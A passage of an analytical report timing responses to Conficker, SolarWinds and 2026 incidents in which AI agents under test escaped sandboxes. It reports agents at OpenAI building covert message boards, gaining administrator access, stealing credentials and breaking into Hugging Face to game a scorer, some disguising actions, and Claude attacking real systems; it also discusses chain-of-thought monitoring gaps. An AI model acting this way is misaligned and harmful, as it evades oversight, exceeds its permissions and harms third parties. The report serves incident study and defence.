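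Missing records slowed the work. Six of the 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA could not reconstruct what had happened on their networks. Some agencies kept their logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, while the intruders had been inside for months. Late detection also made execution longer, because the evidence responders needed had expired before they knew to look for it. More than a year after the order, GAO could report only "a degree of confidence" that the intruders had gone, and it warned that they might still have undiscovered access.

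### If the order had come in half the time

Halving CISA's decision time would have saved at most one day, or 0.4% of the customers' lag. The intruders had stopped distributing their code six months earlier and had chosen their targets long before. Disconnecting Orion a day sooner would have protected whatever they copied through it that day, but not the emails and documents they had already taken.

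A slow order would have been worse than this arithmetic suggests, because FireEye published its findings on 13 December and the intruders learned at the same time as the defenders that their access was about to end. If officials had then argued for three weeks, the intruders could have used Orion to secure other ways in. The opposite happened with the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. People noticed it quickly but took much longer to act together.

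Halving the detection time would have brought the order forward by 128 days, to early August. Most customers would still have installed the tampered updates by then, but the spies would have had four months less to read their victims' mail. GAO noted that the spies could have used their access for far more destructive operations. If they had done so that summer, CISA's December order would have come too late, even if CISA had taken two minutes to issue it instead of two days.

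## Conficker, 2008 to 2009: quick detection, slow joint action

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. From November 2008 it infected millions of Windows machines and gave its creators a way to control them. Security researchers noticed it within two days. They took another twelve weeks to cut off its creators' control, because organisations in several countries had to cooperate and no one had authority over all of them.

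The fullest account is the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members of the coalition that fought the worm. Members also reviewed the draft, so its judgements of what succeeded are largely the coalition's own.

### How the worm got its orders

Every day, each infected machine used the date to compute a new list of 250 web addresses, then checked them for instructions. Conficker's creators could compute the same list and needed to register only one address to reach the machines. To block them, defenders had to register all 250 first. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) explains that defenders could not use the addresses to send the worm their own commands, because it accepted only files with its creators' digital signature.

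Researchers soon worked out how Conficker calculated its lists of addresses and could predict them months ahead. Getting control of the addresses was harder. Each ending, such as .com or .cn, has a registry that manages its addresses. A registry can block an address cheaply, but anyone else has to buy it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2008 | Microsoft publishes a fix for the flaw that the worm will use |
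| 20 November 2008 | Version A starts to spread |
| 22 November 2008 | Microsoft urges customers to install the fix immediately |
| 29 December 2008 | Version B appears |
| 28 January 2009 | A researcher asks for help with blocking, and defenders set up a mailing list |
| 3 February 2009 | Registries agree to block the addresses |
| 12 February 2009 | Microsoft announces the coalition |
| 16 February 2009 | Researchers identify version B++ |
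| 4 March 2009 | Version C starts to spread |
| 1 April 2009 | Machines with version C start using a list of 50,000 addresses |
| 7 April 2009 | Version E appears |

The letters are the ones the coalition used. Microsoft called version C "D", which confused people at the time.

### Two days to notice, twelve weeks to block

For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected machines an hour tried to break into sensors run by SRI International, a research institute. The number began to rise at six in the evening and reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning, according to a *New Scientist* article quoted by the Rendon Group. Microsoft issued its alert a day later. The machines started checking the daily lists only on 26 November, so defenders knew about the worm before its authors could use the lists to give it orders.

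Microsoft first tried to slow the infection to give customers time to install the fix, and in January it released a removal tool. Meanwhile, a few researchers were registering addresses on their own. The security company F-Secure registered some to count the infected machines that contacted them. Support Intelligence, another company, was registering 500 a day, enough to cover versions A and B, and paying for most of them itself. At ordinary prices, that many addresses cost thousands of dollars a day. FireEye had tried the same defence against another network of infected machines, Srizbi, in late 2008, but could afford to continue for only about two weeks, and Srizbi's authors regained control.

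Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) reports that on 28 January Support Intelligence asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's address system, for financial help. Six days later, ICANN met the FBI, Microsoft, security researchers and the three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. The three companies agreed to block the worm's addresses, and ICANN later waived its fees. On 12 February, Microsoft (2009) announced the coalition, soon known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's creators. By that day the group had registered all the worm's addresses for the next ten days, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response* (2009), which reprints a Microsoft case study.

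The table below divides this first round, and the later one against version C, into stages. The cutoff in the table is the point when the worm's authors lost control through the address lists. Existing copies of the worm kept infecting other machines without orders.

| Stage | Versions A and B | Share | Version C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 days | 2% | 2 days | 7% |
| Attribution | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
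| Decision | 73 days | 87% | 26 days, with execution | 93% |
| Execution | 9 days | 11% | – | – |
| Total | 84 days | | 28 days | |

Attribution time counts as zero because the registries did not wait to learn who had written the worm. Nobody had publicly identified its creators by the time the Rendon Group finished its report in 2010. For version C, decision and execution cannot be separated because each registry decided and blocked domains on its own schedule.

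No organised effort existed for the first 67 of the 73 days, although researchers and registries discussed one during January. Once Support Intelligence had asked ICANN for help, full blocking took 15 days. Most of the delay arose because nobody was responsible for bringing the parties together. The decisive meeting took place when they happened to be in Atlanta for a conference on the security of the address system.

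Conficker's creators did little with those weeks. They registered some of the addresses, but Porras and colleagues had not confirmed that they had used any of them to send new software to the infected machines. If the creators had ordered a large attack in December, the defenders' early detection would not have helped much.

### The authors respond

Conficker's developers had already countered one defence. Version A fetched a file from an outside website, and after defenders cut off access to the file, the developers built a copy into version B. Version B++, which researchers identified four days after Microsoft's announcement, could receive updates without using the address lists.

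Version C was a much larger change. It increased the daily list from 250 addresses to 50,000 and the number of endings from 8 to 110, most of them national ones such as .fr and .ca. It also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other. SRI's *Conficker C Analysis* (2009) estimated that as little as 15% of version B's code remained, and suggested that the longer list might be a direct response to the blocking. Conficker's developers were following security research closely. Version C repaired a flaw in an encryption routine with the same fix that the routine's inventor's group had made, although the flaw had become widely known only on 19 February.

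Version C reached machines through addresses that the Working Group was supposed to control. Some machines updated on 5 March, and more updated after human errors left one address unregistered on 10 March and another on 17 March. In all, nearly a million machines moved to version C. One missed address could let this many machines update because those running version A or B checked every address on their list.

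### A hundred registries in four weeks

Version C was programmed to make infected machines start using the long list on 1 April. This gave the Working Group a deadline, but it now needed help from registries in more than a hundred countries and territories. ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong, and others led to people with no authority to act. Several registries wanted to check their national laws first. One accused ICANN of threatening it, which the Rendon Group attributes to a misunderstanding.

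China had cooperated more readily than the group expected. The registry for .cn, which has close ties to the government, agreed in February, soon after a public holiday, to block the addresses and then did so quickly. According to some analysts, it also took over addresses that already had owners without checking who they were. In most countries, that would have caused serious protests. Elsewhere, the group had to investigate addresses on the worm's list that already had owners, including one on the list for 13 March that belonged to Southwest Airlines.

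Some national registries would not block anything without a court order. Piscitello warns that even a day's wait for a court can hinder the response when the list changes daily. That matters less once responders can compute the lists months ahead, because they can ask a court early. A registry that refused altogether was a more serious problem. Each machine with version C tried 500 of the day's 50,000 addresses, chosen at random from 116 endings (some countries had more than one). A single unblocked ending would have left about 430 addresses open every day. If the authors had registered all of them, the chance that a machine missed every one would have been

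(1 − 430/50,000)^500 ≈ 0.013

The worm's authors had made clerical errors less dangerous and refusals much more dangerous. A single forgotten address would have let only about 1% of the machines online reach them within a day, while a refusal would have let about 99% do so.

Accounts differ on how many registries agreed. Microsoft's case study says all 110 domain endings were covered by 1 April. The Rendon Group says the vast majority of national registries cooperated, but a few thought the request would break their countries' rules. The Rendon Group's account is more believable, since Piscitello also describes refusals. But the group also says the defenders blocked every address on 1 April, and does not explain how they dealt with the registries that refused.

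The second round took a third as long as the first and covered almost 14 times as many domain endings. By then the group had a mailing list and a fee waiver, its members knew each other, and everyone knew the deadline.

A week later, Conficker's authors got around the blocking by distributing version E over the direct links between infected machines. This version installed a program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. Some members of the Working Group had already suspected that the list of 50,000 addresses was a decoy to keep them busy.

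### Nobody could give orders

Nobody could order the registries, or even the members of the Working Group, to act, whereas in the SolarWinds case CISA could order civilian agencies to disconnect a program. One member told the Rendon Group that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Many of the volunteers had full-time jobs and worked on the worm at night and at weekends, so they had little time to double-check the lists. Some thought two or three paid staff might have prevented the March errors, while others thought errors would have happened anyway.

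The coalition also became harder to run as it grew. It needed more members to reach the registries, but by late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members worried that the worm's creators might be reading it. Members had suggested splitting into smaller groups in February, and they did so in mid-March. The US government's computer emergency team didn't join the list until around mid-March, almost four months after the worm appeared. Most members who discussed the government with the interviewers said that it took information from the group and gave none back.

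A central authority might not have done better at everything. Competing companies joined partly because decisions required consensus, so no rival could overrule them. Several members thought that US government leadership would have politicised cooperation with other countries. Informal contacts worked well among people who already trusted each other but less well with strangers, and some researchers who could have helped stayed out because nobody had invited them.

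The volunteers also could not keep up that pace for long. When asked whether they could have handled two threats of this size at once, one said they would have found a way and another said there was "no chance". A third thought they had already faced two at once, and that another malicious program, Zeus, had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

### Authors blocked, machines still infected

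The Working Group kept Conficker's authors from regaining control of most machines infected with versions A and B. All but one of the members interviewed considered the effort at least a qualified success in preventing a major attack. Their judgment is hard to verify, because nobody knows what the authors had planned. The Rendon Group remarks that the worm's authors did not seem to have tried their hardest, and the publicity may have scared them off.

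Removing the worm went badly. A year after it appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had version A or B. Microsoft had published the fix before the worm existed, but someone had to install it on each machine, and pirated copies of Windows often went without updates. The defenders could not fix the machines themselves. A manager at one registry complained that a Canadian law against running programs on other people's computers also prevented researchers from releasing a cure.

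Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. National centres for cleaning up infected computers had made no visible difference. The worm's creators had lost control of it, which may even have slowed the clean-up, since some internet providers may have decided that an idle worm was not worth contacting customers about. According to *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), companies that install network monitoring at industrial sites still find worms more than a decade old, on machines that cannot easily be updated or switched off.

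The blocking also had to continue for as long as the machines stayed infected. Most national registries agreed to continue it until the end of 2009, and some later withdrew. If a cutoff depends on voluntary cooperation, responders may have to secure that cooperation again long after the emergency.

### Where the comparison with an AI fails

People took between two and seven weeks to write each new version of Conficker, and the Working Group could only just keep up. A rogue AI that can program might change its methods within hours. If it changed them once a day, it would go through 28 versions in the time the group took to prepare for version C.

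Researchers could also predict the worm's future behaviour from its code, including the daily addresses and the date of 1 April, but a copy of an AI model would not give responders a comparable schedule. The worm depended on its authors for new orders, so blocking their messages limited what it could do. An AI that makes its own decisions could carry on without orders.

The AI might be easier to stop than Conficker in one respect. Conficker could survive on any neglected PC, but a large AI model needs powerful hardware that far fewer people own. Responders would have to persuade data-centre operators rather than millions of PC owners, which is closer to the task the Working Group managed than to the one it failed at.

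## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI controlled the machines the agents ran on, so it could have stopped them without a registry's help or a government's order. Some of its staff had seen an agent breaking the rules in late May, but the company did not permanently stop the agents until 20 July at the earliest.

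### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, and on a research model it never planned to release. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could use Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some then collected Hugging Face users' login tokens that were already public, broke into Hugging Face's production servers, and copied private data and source code.

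Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. It found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they feared it would check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores.

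About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks on the message board were among those 198.

The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Detection should have been about as easy as it ever gets, because the harm was a by-product, the agents had no obvious reason to hide from staff, and the developer could record everything on the machines they used.

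### OpenAI's clock

The times below are in UTC, and most come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access |
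| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 4 July | Artifactory fails under the load of the agents' activity |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident and then take Artifactory offline |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt Artifactory comes online |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
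| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action in the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises a new alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
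| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the research model's family has shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

The first unauthorised action may have come before 8 May. OpenAI's records show that an agent wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April, though writing a file is not obviously a violation. On 8 May, by contrast, an agent tried to break out. OpenAI had mistakenly given it a task that depended on online documents it could not open, and it looked for another way to get them.

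### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI devotes one sentence to the late-May sighting, reporting that an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Whatever that team did with the information, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance.

Responders made more progress on the alert of 27 June, which concerned agents probing OpenAI's internal network. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

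The responders may have thought the alert showed the test working as intended, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe and break things. But they also knew that isolated agents were talking to each other and that a shared service was being used to move through the network, neither of which the test called for. The eight days until 5 July therefore fit the decision stage better than detection. They could still be counted as detection because nobody had yet found the administrator access that the agents had gained the evening before the alert, so the responders recognised the misbehaviour without knowing how bad it was.

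By 29 June, the agents were running their own code on the Artifactory server. They also shared credentials and techniques there until the load brought the service down late on 4 July. The outage led to the second look, and the eight days might have been longer if the agents had put less load on the server.

### The cutoff of 5 July

Responders moved fast once they looked again. They found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that the agents had taken over Artifactory. Within five and a half hours of opening the incident, they had taken Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt copy. They also blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker the next day.

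The cutoff lasted about two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and just after midnight an agent reached a public website. By that afternoon, agents had built a new message board using a different method. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained during the weeks when a message board and a route to the internet were available. Its retrospective review also found that training had rewarded some models for improvising such channels.

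Responders had repaired only a program. The rebuild also wiped the old messages, but as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same model then went back to the same unsolvable tasks with access to the same service. Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment before removing the threat applies here, although OpenAI's responders thought they were dealing with a security flaw and did not know there was a threat to remove.

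This makes it doubtful that a quicker decision on 27 June would have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the on-call staff had stopped the run that day, found and fixed the flaw, and resumed two days later, the agents would probably have found another way out, as they did in July. An earlier stop would have helped only if somebody had also asked why isolated agents were talking to each other and kept the tests off until they had an answer. One team had part of the evidence in May and the on-call staff had more in June, but it never reached the people who approved the restart. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though in the technical report it published the same day it wrote "could have".

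### Ten days to stop every copy

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. That interval includes reading the alert, tracing it to ExploitGym and deciding to act, and it is very short compared with the earlier cases.

At 14:43 the agents stole credentials that let them read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. By 16:00 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a problem within thirty minutes of a severe alert. Under that rule, a pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents got those secrets.

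In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and initially cut off all outbound network access from the research sandboxes. OpenAI dates its first containment measures to 20 July, but its timeline shows responders stopping runs the previous evening. Execution therefore began on the 19th and reached a first effective cutoff on the 20th.

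OpenAI then needed until 29 July to shut down the rest of the model family. On 23 July staff reported that all of the research model's workloads had stopped, and they locked down its weights, the files needed to run it. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model, which the earlier sweep had missed because it was getting so little traffic.

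The timetable lists no actions by agents after the evening of 19 July, so these later steps probably removed a danger rather than stopped an attack. But OpenAI still overlooked a copy of its own model, even though it was searching its own machines and nobody was resisting. It is now building tools to find and halt tests by workload, agent or type of task, which suggests its responders had to search for the tests without such tools in July.

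### Hugging Face's clock

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents. The first took place at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). On 9 July the agents were mostly escaping from OpenAI and preparing on other companies' services. The intrusion into Hugging Face is better timed from 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents first obtained secrets from its servers. The last action came 57 hours and 36 minutes later.

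Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during those hours. According to noze's summary of the company's findings, the alerts were not given enough priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credited an AI system that sorts security alerts with connecting the signals and revealing the intrusion. These accounts can both be true if the system made the connection late. The security team had decided to cut network access before the agents' last action, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July.

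So the staff recognized the intrusion at some point between early Saturday and Monday afternoon. If they recognized it at noon on Monday, detection took 96% of the 57.6 hours. If they recognized it at noon on Sunday, it took 54%. Detection took less than half the time only if they recognized the intrusion before about 09:30 on Sunday. A later recognition is much easier to believe, because otherwise the staff knew about the intruder for more than a day before cutting it off.

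The weekend may have played a part. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not work in July. All three alerts at OpenAI also fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Agents in a test don't stop for weekends, and these took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They began taking source code early on Monday, so cutting them off on Sunday evening would have prevented that, but they had already taken the credentials.

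Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, after which the attack wound down. They don't know why the runs ended, but OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion, so it cannot have stopped them in response. If those runs had continued, the agents might have done far more damage before Monday afternoon.

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first gave its logs to commercial AI models, which refused to analyse them because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The speed also mattered for cutting off the agents' access, because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, and revoking only those would not have shut the agents out.

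### How the two companies found the match

Hugging Face cut the agents off without knowing whose they were, and it still did not know when it announced the intrusion on 16 July. By then it had reported the attack to the police.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data.

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders traced the agents' activity to an account on another company's storage service, where the agents had stored stolen credentials and tools. The files the responders preserved from it included login details for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time for help revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies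 this exchange, which OpenAI described in its talk at the Black Hat security conference, as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account in its own investigation, which made a coincidence very unlikely.

By the time the intrusion was matched to OpenAI's agents, seven days had passed since it ended and four since Hugging Face announced it. The delay did not slow Hugging Face's own response, because its network was already closed to the agents. It did not delay OpenAI's cutoff either, because responders had begun stopping the runs the evening before. But the missing link had left agents running at OpenAI, where they broke further into the company's own systems from 13 to 19 July. During that time, Hugging Face was the only company that knew a rogue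 AI was active, and it did not know where the AI was running.

The two companies seem to have missed a chance when they were in contact on 17 July. If they had compared technical evidence that day, and if Hugging Face had already found the server address in its logs, OpenAI could have started investigating two days before its own alert. That might have spared OpenAI the worst of what happened on 19 July, though it would have been too late to help Hugging Face. But OpenAI had no particular reason to suspect itself, because it had fixed what it took to be the problem less than two weeks earlier.

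### Which stage took longest

The partial cutoff of 5 July failed, so OpenAI's lag has two rounds. Suppose the clock starts on 8 May, and the late-May sighting counts as recognition. In whole days, up to the first effective cutoff on 20 July, the sum is

T = (18 + 0 + 40 + 0) + (14 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 73

The decision stage took 40 days, from the sighting on 26 May to the cutoff on 5 July. The second round of detection took 14 days, from that cutoff to the alert on 19 July. Attribution counts as zero days in both rounds because, once responders had decided to act, tracing the activity to a test run took hours at most. Executing the first cutoff also took only hours.

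Other choices give other answers:

| Clock starts | Staff recognise the problem | Detection | Decision | Execution | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May, first attempt to break out | 26 May | 32 days | 40 days | 1 day | Decision |
| 8 May | 27 June | 64 days | 8 days | 1 day | Detection |
| 8 May | 5 July | 72 days | Hours | 1 day | Detection |
| 26 June, administrator access | 27 June | 15 days | 8 days | 1 day | Detection |
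| 8 July, back on the internet | 19 July | 11 days | Hours | 1 day | Detection |
| 11 July, Hugging Face intrusion | 19 July | 8 days | Hours | 1 day | Detection |
| 19 July, alert | 19 July | Hours | Hours | 1 day | Execution |

If the cutoff is complete only when the last checkpoint stops on 29 July, execution takes nine days longer in every row. This changes which stage takes longest only in the row that counts from 11 July, where execution takes 10 days and detection 8.

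Detection comes out longest on most of these counts, and the second row seems the fairest of those that start in May.

On that reading, detection took 88% of the 73 days. The first row depends on whether the team that saw the agents in May could start a response. Arguably, anyone who can call the security team can start a response, in which case the problem was that the warning was not passed on.

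The labels also don't show how the stages depended on each other. The 14 days of second-round detection resulted from OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July. If OpenAI had kept the tests off until somebody understood the message board, there would have been nothing to detect in that round.

### Reuters' account and OpenAI's

 

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Reuters then reported that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, when staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and that the two companies first spoke about the hack on or around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained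 "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* carries the full Reuters story, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* summarises it.

OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, confirms most of Reuters' timing. It dates the alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also concludes from the report that OpenAI learned of the breach a week late. The report corrects Reuters on one point. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, though only as a worried customer.

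OpenAI's statement that it found the activity internally is accurate only in a narrow sense, because the company did not detect the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening. Six days after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI's tool detected agents attacking the company's own systems. By OpenAI's account, those attacks played no part in the intrusion, and at first nobody saw a connection. OpenAI later worked backwards from the attacks to the intrusion.

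### What the outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood investigation cannot show how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI limited the investigation's scope to 26 June through 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, the earlier incidents in training and the later attacks on OpenAI's systems. The alert of 27 June falls within the dates, but the investigators were studying the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's. Nearly all the times in OpenAI's half of the calculation therefore come from OpenAI's own account.

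Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the recorded agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the report mentions any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

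### Whether today's monitoring would have caught it

One of OpenAI's unchecked claims is that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring uses AI to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes as it works. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come by 04:38 on 10 July, at least nine days before the actual alert. Detection would then have come at most 53 hours after the restart, instead of 276.

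The claim is plausible. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some remarked that it was probably unauthorised. Before the incident, OpenAI already used monitors of this kind on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. The gap in July was in coverage, which is much easier to fix than a missing technology.

But OpenAI worked this out afterwards, having used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors in its review better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system benefited from the same work, catching these agents is a fairly easy test. A system that reads reasoning may also do worse against a model that keeps its intentions out of what it writes. The claim doesn't cover how many false alarms staff would have had to sort through that day.

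On 27 June a tool raised an alert, and responders investigated it and found the message board, but the test continued. Monitoring that paged the security team would therefore have helped Hugging Face only if the person who answered the page had reached a different conclusion. Other developers also run tests like these with their safeguards lowered, and the incident prompted Anthropic to review its own.

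## Tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, 2026

Anthropic began its review on Thursday, 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reviewers found signs that Anthropic's model, Claude, had reached the internet during hacking tests, and the company stopped all such tests the same day. The following Tuesday, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ended one of its own tests within an hour of an alert. Both organisations responded much faster than OpenAI had after its 27 June alert. But AISI's agents had been misbehaving for more than two days when the test ended, and Anthropic's earliest known incident was about six months old.

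| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks an outsider's machine |
| April | Date of the earliest incidents that Anthropic's first review will find |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 25 July | Agents in AISI's test start acting outside its limits |
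| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the victims |
| 28 July, morning | AISI receives an alert and ends all runs within an hour |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

### Three months unnoticed at Anthropic

In the tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude mostly treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

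In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of those runs hit the same company, so there were three victims. The earliest incidents date to April. Casar (2026), a US congressman who has demanded Anthropic's logs, dates the incident involving an internal research model to June.

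Staff had identified all three incidents by Friday, 24 July, and notified Irregular and the victims on Monday. They reached only two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. An organisation that Claude broke into in April would have gone at least 88 days without knowing about it, more than three times Mandiant's 2025 median for intrusions that victims learned about from outsiders.

Anthropic had relied largely on the test environment itself to contain the model. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample is a poor way to find something this rare. The six runs amounted to one in about 23,500. If staff had checked a random tenth of all the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

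1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

For a 90% chance, they would have had to check almost a third of the runs, and more checking also produces more false alarms.

Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that the company had not answered his question about whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual traffic before 23 July. If someone did see it, part of the three months might belong to the decision stage, as with the late-May sighting at OpenAI.

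### What the first review missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and left much of the first search to AI agents, which overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR's ongoing independent investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company disclosed it on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

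The fourth incident took at least 182 days to detect, from the end of January to the start of August. The cutoff came before detection because Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests in July, including those in which nobody had yet found a problem. If Anthropic had stopped only the tests with known incidents, this test might have kept running.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That makes a fifth serious case unlikely, although Anthropic again relied on an AI to do most of the reading.

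### How the runs ended

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. To limit the harm from a run, people would have had to complete all four stages of the response within those hours. By 23 July the known runs were long over, so the stop could only prevent new incidents. If staff had found the April intrusions within a week and closed the route to the internet, the June incident would probably not have happened.

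The research model stopped by itself once it recognised that it had broken into a real company's systems. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

A way to quit might have ended the run before any harm. The model had started looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down automatically, making its task impossible. In another set of replays, Anthropic gave it a command for abandoning a broken task, and it always quit within four turns of discovering that the machine was gone. The model in the January incident had also broken its own target. It tried to leave the task eight times and could not, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. An exit like this works without anyone detecting anything, but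 only if the AI is willing to use it, so it would do little against an AI with a goal of its own.

### An automatic removal at PyPI

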